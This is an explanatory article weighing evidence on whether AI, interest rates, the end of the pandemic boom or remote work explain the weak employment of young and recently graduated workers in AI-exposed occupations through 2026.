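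Iscenko and Curto Millet analyzed 238 million US job postings collected by the data company Lightcast, using the same AI exposure scores as the Stanford study. Postings in the most exposed quintile of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as interest rates began to rise, and fell sharply for the rest of the year. About 38% of workers in that quintile are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed quintile. The researchers consider these industries especially sensitive to the cost of capital.

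They also explain how a general hiring freeze could look like a decline specific to young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them. The Stanford study could therefore find a steep decline among young workers even if employers had cut hiring equally at every level of seniority. In the Lightcast data, junior and senior postings in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel.

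Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond to the point about aging by noting a similar divergence among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that do not require a degree. In both groups, exposed and less exposed jobs are more alike in how much they depend on new hires, so aging should distort the comparison less. This weakens the objection, but the parallel fall in junior and senior postings still does not fit well with the claim that AI mainly replaces beginners.

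The two sides draw opposite conclusions about interest rates from a 2020 study by Gregor Zens and colleagues on how rate changes affect different occupations. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite its finding that rate shocks do more harm to workers whose tasks are easy to automate. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used the study's data in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) and found that the occupations most exposed to AI are on average less exposed to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little AI exposure.

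Controlling for interest-rate exposure barely changes the Stanford result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the difference in young workers' employment growth between the quintiles most and least exposed to AI goes from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points, and from 19.3 to 17.4 in their larger set of firms.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers acknowledge that the measure comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects effects on industries that produce goods. It may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. The data also don't distinguish workers by age. If higher rates hurt young software developers or consultants in a way the measure misses, the control could not remove that effect.

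Tucker tests the same explanation with a different method and finds that industries with high AI exposure are not especially sensitive to unexpected changes in monetary policy. Tucker's upper estimate is that rate shocks through 2023 explain a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment. Tucker finds no evidence that these shocks explain the rapid fall in hires where AI exposure is highest. Interest rates therefore probably contributed to the decline, but most of it needs another explanation.

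### Trends before and after ChatGPT

Iscenko and Curto Millet's second argument is that companies were unlikely to have reorganized their staff around AI quickly enough to explain the decline. By June 2023, nearly half of the employment decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had already happened. OpenAI had opened ChatGPT's technology to outside developers only that March, and did not release its version for companies until August. Even in late 2023, fewer than 10% of large businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services within six months.

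*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) also dates the decline to before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Frank is affiliated with the Stanford lab that produced the payroll study, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the finding as a reason not to read their own results as causal. The Harvard economist David Deming has pointed out that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out.

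Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept much of this. In their February 2026 reply, they reported that the decline in AI-exposed jobs became significant only in 2024 once they adjusted for changes affecting whole firms. They attributed the earlier declines at least partly to other factors. The later date answers the objection that AI could not have had an effect so quickly, but it also makes the 2023 decline poor evidence of AI's effects. The firm-adjusted estimates have since become less robust.

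Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, found a similar date in job postings. They used a language model to score the tasks in 9.4 million US postings from January 2021 to June 2025, so that an occupation's exposure to AI could change as employers rewrote the job. After the third quarter of 2023, employers shifted hiring away from the more exposed jobs. That shift accounts for 52% of the decline in average exposure, and changes to the tasks within similar jobs account for 39%.

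The timing fits the arrival of AI products for companies, but other details fit less well. Average exposure had already begun to fall in 2022, and it partly recovered after 2023, while AI was improving quickly. The shift also came earlier in senior jobs than in junior ones.

The Stanford payroll data going back to 2018 show how much of the decline merely reversed a pandemic boom. The figures compare employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed quintiles:

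- By mid-2020, the exposed jobs had gained about 13 percentage points on the others, relative to 2018–2019.
- They then lost about 30 points by mid-2026.
- Of those 30 points, 13 undid the pandemic gain and 17 took the exposed jobs below their old relative position.

The pandemic gain had disappeared by November 2022, so almost all of the 17-point decline came after ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal would have ended then. The decline continued for more than three years, even after interest rates stabilized and began to fall.

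This is a good argument against treating the whole decline as a correction for pandemic overhiring, but a weaker one against attributing it to a lasting hiring slump. The economy-wide hires rate was also back near its 2019 level in November 2022 and kept falling afterward. Because people take four years to pass through the 22-to-25 age group, a permanent cut in hiring would keep reducing employment in that group for about four years, even if hiring fell no further. The continued decline could therefore be a delayed result of hiring cuts in 2022 and 2023, provided that employers made larger cuts in exposed jobs.

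It is unclear whether exposed jobs normally suffer more in a slump. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that postings for these jobs fell further than others in early 2020, long before generative AI could have affected them. But in the payroll data, hiring in exposed jobs held up better during the pandemic. The pandemic closed restaurants and shops while office staff worked from home, so that downturn may be a poor guide to the effects of higher interest rates.

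### AI as a possible cause of slow hiring

AI could be one reason employers are hiring less, though much of this dispute treats slow hiring and AI as competing explanations. In Dario Amodei's scenario, for example, companies respond to AI by leaving positions empty before they lay anyone off. The St. Louis Fed's calculation would count any openings lost this way as part of the cyclical shortage of job openings, because its AI measure covers only demand for AI skills.

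A report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and RAISE US, co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, argues for a connection. It estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path, about 31.9 million instead of 33.4 million, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). The researchers found that the shortfall came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

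White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. A slowdown that affected all employers equally would not produce such a difference. But the estimated shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs depends on the assumption that white-collar employment would have kept growing at its old pace, and it covers workers of all ages. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall.

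Their evidence on entry-level jobs is more relevant to graduates, though the change is small. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. That share hardly changed across the broader economy.

If caution and interest rates are mainly responsible, office hiring should recover with the rest of the economy, whereas if AI is, it should stay weak even as other hiring picks up. Irwin reports that US job openings rose by 214,000 in October 2026. Openings grew by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, two largely white-collar sectors that together more than accounted for the increase. That favors the cyclical explanation, but it is one month of data, and the hires rate did not move. Openings may also have become a less reliable sign of hiring, since research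 cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggests that generative AI leads employers to post more jobs with less intention of filling them.

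## Remote work and the unemployment of the class of 2026

Remote work is another common explanation for young people's trouble finding office jobs. It spread in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, and mostly in the kinds of work that AI can also do. A study of one's effect can therefore easily pick up the effect of the other. David Deming, who dates the fall in junior hiring to before ChatGPT, told NPR that the cause looks "more like remote work".

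### Training beginners at a distance

In *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026) argue that new graduates need a lot of teaching and that colleagues teach them less when they work remotely. A manager who expects this will prefer an experienced applicant for a job on a distributed team.

The evidence for this mechanism comes from one Fortune 500 company. People who sat next to their teammates got more feedback and mentoring. Even a short distance between teammates sharply reduced the feedback, and younger workers lost the most. Later, when everyone worked in isolation, those who had sat beside their teammates produced better work than those who had not.

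The company's hiring followed the same pattern. While its offices were closed, it hired fewer inexperienced people and more experienced ones. When the offices reopened, it went back to hiring younger workers for teams in one place, but it kept choosing more experienced people for teams spread across several places. This difference between teams is the strongest part of the evidence, because a weak economy would probably have affected hiring for both.

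The evidence still comes from only one company, and people in other jobs, such as accountants or consultants, may learn differently. A reader noted in a comment under the post that the workers were software engineers at an online retailer, where code reviews make feedback easy to measure. The reader also noted that sitting together reduced programming output in the short run, especially among senior staff.

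### What the 64% refers to

Emanuel and colleagues use CPS data for the country as a whole. They divide graduates' occupations into those that people can easily do from home, such as software engineering, and those they cannot, such as mechanical engineering. Within each group, they compare the unemployment rate of graduates aged 18 to 28 with that of older graduates.

In remote-friendly occupations, young graduates' unemployment rose by almost 1 percentage point between 2017–19 and 2022–24, while older graduates' unemployment fell slightly. In other occupations, young graduates did worse relative to older graduates in 2020 but soon returned to their earlier position. Given how many young graduates work in remote-friendly occupations, the researchers calculate that remote work explains 64% of the rise in unemployment among all young graduates.

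Unemployment among graduates under 29 rose slightly, from an average of 3.1% in 2017–19 to 3.7% in 2022–25. If remote work accounts for 64% of that 0.6-point rise, its share is about 0.4 points. This figure is approximate because the 64% estimate only covers the period up to 2024.

The New York Fed series shows a much larger increase for graduates aged 22 to 27, from 3.6% in March 2019 to 5.6% in March 2026. The 64% does not apply to this 2-point increase. If remote work added the same 0.4 points to unemployment in this group, it would explain about a fifth of the increase. Emanuel and colleagues find a smaller increase partly because they average over four years, including 2022, when jobs were plentiful, and include people up to age 28.

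Most of the larger increase is also recent. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. Remote work had already quadrupled by early 2023 and has stayed common since, so it does not easily explain a further rise. It could still have contributed if employers accepted the cost of training beginners remotely while workers were scarce, but not once they could be choosier.

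Another problem is that the CPS assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. A computer science graduate whose only job was waiting tables would presumably count as a waiter, and someone who has never worked has no occupation to classify as remote-friendly or not. Emanuel and colleagues do not explain how they treat people who have never worked, although their argument is about graduates looking for a first job.

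Another reader suggested that experienced workers had taken the remote jobs because they wanted them. The reply under the post is that this would require many people to change occupations, for example from mechanical to software engineering, and that the share of the labor force in remote-friendly occupations has barely changed.

The post is less convincing on AI. Emanuel and colleagues report that the differences between younger and older workers persist when they hold AI exposure constant, and that youth unemployment began rising before AI spread widely. But the 64% estimate stops in 2024, so it doesn't cover any effect AI had in 2025 and 2026. They acknowledge that AI may matter more in the future.

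### Separating remote work from AI

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) is the broadest attempt to separate the effects of remote work from those of AI. It uses records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. By 2025, the share of new hires going to early-career workers was 8% to 11% below its 2019 level in all four countries, according to the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring*.

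Lambert and Schindler argue that earlier researchers blamed AI too soon for the fall in early-career hiring. People in occupations with high AI exposure also tend to work from home, so a study that measures only AI exposure includes any harm from remote work in its estimate of AI's effect. When they consider both, the fall in hiring follows remote work more closely, and remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI.

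Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this on the Stanford payroll data, using remote-work figures from Lambert and Schindler. The table shows how far employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed quintile fell short of growth in the least exposed, from November 2022 to June 2026. The last column uses an older measure of whether people can do a job from home.

| Firms in the sample | No control (points) | Control for remote work (points) | Control for whether remote work is possible (points) |
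|---|---|---|---|
| With records since 2018 | −17.9 | −15.2 | −17.3 |
| With records since 2021 | −19.3 | −18.5 | −17.1 |

Controlling for remote work removes at most 15% of the difference here. The estimate of −15.2 has a 95% confidence interval of about −24 to −6, so the true reduction could be much larger or zero. For workers aged 26 to 30, the control makes the decline in the most exposed jobs slightly larger, when it would be expected to make the decline smaller if remote work were the cause.

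The studies' different starting dates may explain part of the disagreement. Lambert and Schindler compare hiring with its level before the pandemic, while the Stanford estimates begin in November 2022, after the shift to remote work. The Stanford estimates therefore mostly exclude any harm that the shift did to young workers in 2020 and 2021, which Lambert and Schindler's comparison includes.

The two studies also measure different outcomes. Lambert and Schindler measure the early-career share of new hires, which can fall when employers hire additional experienced workers, even if they hire as many beginners as before. The Stanford study counts young people in full-time jobs, mostly at larger American firms. Its control works only by occupation, whereas Lambert and Schindler also compare regions and firms, which can help separate the effects of remote work and AI exposure when they occur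 together in the same occupations.

A third test gives a result in between. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, use the CPS, which asks people whether they telework. They find that the number of workers under 30 fell in occupations where AI exposure rose most. Controlling for the change in each occupation's telework share since 2023 barely changes the estimated decline. Controlling for the level of telework as well shrinks the estimate by up to about half and makes it less precise.

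Remote work is therefore a serious alternative to AI as an explanation, but in the American data through mid-2026 it explains at most half of the decline in young people's employment. The rest is not necessarily due to AI, since interest rates and other changes also affected office work.

### Graduate unemployment in summer 2026

These comparisons all rely on sorting jobs by AI exposure or remote work. A simpler test is whether unemployment among new graduates is unusually high. Larry Fink, the chief executive of the asset manager BlackRock, had worried that the class of 2026 could face the "highest unemployment rate among them in years", even without a recession.

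Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked this with CPS data for June, July and August. Their sample is people aged 22 to 25 whose highest degree is a bachelor's and who are no longer enrolled. Unemployment in this group is nearly 2 percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year because each new class starts looking for work at once, so they compare summers only with other summers.

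The paper examines 2026 because companies may only now be using AI widely enough for an effect to show. It quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who has said that AI was not good enough before December 2025 to do the jobs that companies were cutting.

The unemployment rate for recent college graduates was 7.3% in summer 2026, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026). It was 6.3% in summer 2022 and 7.8% in summer 2024. These rates are higher than the New York Fed's because they cover younger people and only the summer months.

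Fink's fear did not come true, since the rate was half a point lower than two years earlier. Recent graduates' unemployment also did not rise significantly relative to that of graduates aged 30 to 49 or of non-graduates their own age.

The official unemployment rate leaves out graduates who want a job but are not searching, perhaps because they are moving or have not started yet. Fairlie and Wu call them the "sidelined unemployed". Including them raises the rate by nearly 2 percentage points, but the adjusted rate still shows no significant increase in 2026.

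A finding of "no significant increase" does not rule out an increase, especially in a small group. Suppose the survey reached 3,000 such graduates each summer. The difference between two summers' rates would have a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points either way, and a true rise would have to be about 1.8 points for the survey to detect it four times out of five. Using several earlier summers would narrow the margin, while interviewing the same people in consecutive months would widen it. The 1-point rise between 2022 and 2026 could easily be due to chance, but a real rise of that size could also fail to reach significance.

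Because Fairlie and Wu look for a jump in 2026, they would miss any harm AI had already done by 2024, when the rate was higher. Their comparison with young non-graduates could also miss harm. If AI made it harder for both groups to find work, the difference between them could stay flat while both did worse.

Fairlie and Wu also tested whether unemployment in 2026 was higher in particular occupations. They found some evidence that unemployment was linked to the availability of remote work, which fits the argument of Emanuel and colleagues. They found no significant link with AI exposure.

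### Fewer young workers without more unemployment

Payroll data show fewer young people in AI-exposed jobs, yet young graduates' unemployment has not jumped. According to TechSpot, both can be true if young people find jobs in other fields or fewer of them look for work. Dominski and colleagues can examine this more closely because they measure employment and unemployment in the same survey.

They score how much of each occupation's work AI could do at four stages, from the machine learning that preceded ChatGPT to the AI agents of 2026, then rank occupations by how much the score rose. The increase correlates fairly well with the share of workers who say they use generative AI at work (0.71 across 141 occupations).

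They then compare the first half of 2023 with the first half of 2026, controlling for the age, education, sex, race and region of each occupation's workers. The table shows the change associated with a one-standard-deviation larger rise in exposure, which is about the difference between an average office-support job and an average computer job. The figures after "±" are 95% margins of error.

| Group | Number of workers | Unemployment rate (points) |
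|---|---|---|
| All workers under 30 | −8% (±4) | −0.04 (±0.6) |
| Under 30, no bachelor's degree | −10% (±5) | −0.5 (±0.8) |
| Under 30, bachelor's degree or more | −3% (±7) | about +0.5 |
| All ages, bachelor's degree or more | +3% (±3) | +0.55 (±0.4) |

For young workers as a whole, employment fell but unemployment did not rise. Dominski and colleagues attribute this to fewer people entering these occupations. The survey records a 24-year-old laid off by a call center as an unemployed customer service worker. It would not record the same person in that category if the call center had never hired them, even if they spent months looking for a job there.

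They checked this by linking each person's interviews from one month to the next. In more exposed occupations, the number of young people entering from unemployment or outside the labor force fell by 0.5 a month for every 100 young workers, a drop that is significant only at the 10% level. Departures did not increase. Among young people without a degree, the fall in entrants was twice as large and statistically clearer.

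This explains why unemployment can look flat within an occupation, but it does not fully explain Fairlie and Wu's result. Their rate covers all graduates who are looking for work, including those who have never had a job. If employers had shut many of them out, the rate should have risen unless they settled for other work or stopped wanting a job.

A more likely reason is that the employment decline fell mainly on young people without degrees. The estimate for young graduates is −3%, but the true figure could easily be zero. Office and administrative support jobs account for 42% of the overall decline among under-30s, with customer service contributing the most. Computer and mathematical jobs, where AI exposure rose most, account for only 2%. In the payroll data, the link with AI exposure was also clearest in occupations with few graduates.

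The size of the decline is less certain than the table suggests. Three-year comparisons ending in 2025 show a decline of 3% to 5%, and the 8% figure depends on the first two quarters of 2026. AI agents came into wide use at work in those quarters, but two quarters are too few to separate their effect from that of other changes. Dominski and colleagues do not claim to have measured a causal effect, but they find almost no such decline before ChatGPT, when they compare late 2021 and most of 2022 with the same quarters three years earlier.

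Graduates' unemployment is the exception to this pattern. At every age, it rose by about half a point more in occupations with a larger increase in exposure. The unemployed graduates had already worked in these occupations, so they must have lost or left a job there. Reduced entry therefore cannot fully explain their unemployment, although slower rehiring could prolong it. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that since the arrival of large language models, the job-finding rate has fallen more among workers with high AI exposure and adoption than among others.

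Fairlie and Wu could also easily have missed an increase of half a point. But that estimate comes from comparing some occupations with others, so it does not show that AI raised graduate unemployment nationally by that amount.

A 2026 study of California unemployment claims by Hyman and colleagues, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, also found suggestive signs of more layoffs among college-educated workers in AI-exposed jobs. The payroll data show no such rise in departures among young workers. Both results may be right, since the California study covers college-educated workers in one state and the payroll data include young people without degrees. Claims records also provide little information about new graduates, because people generally qualify for unemployment benefits only after losing a job.
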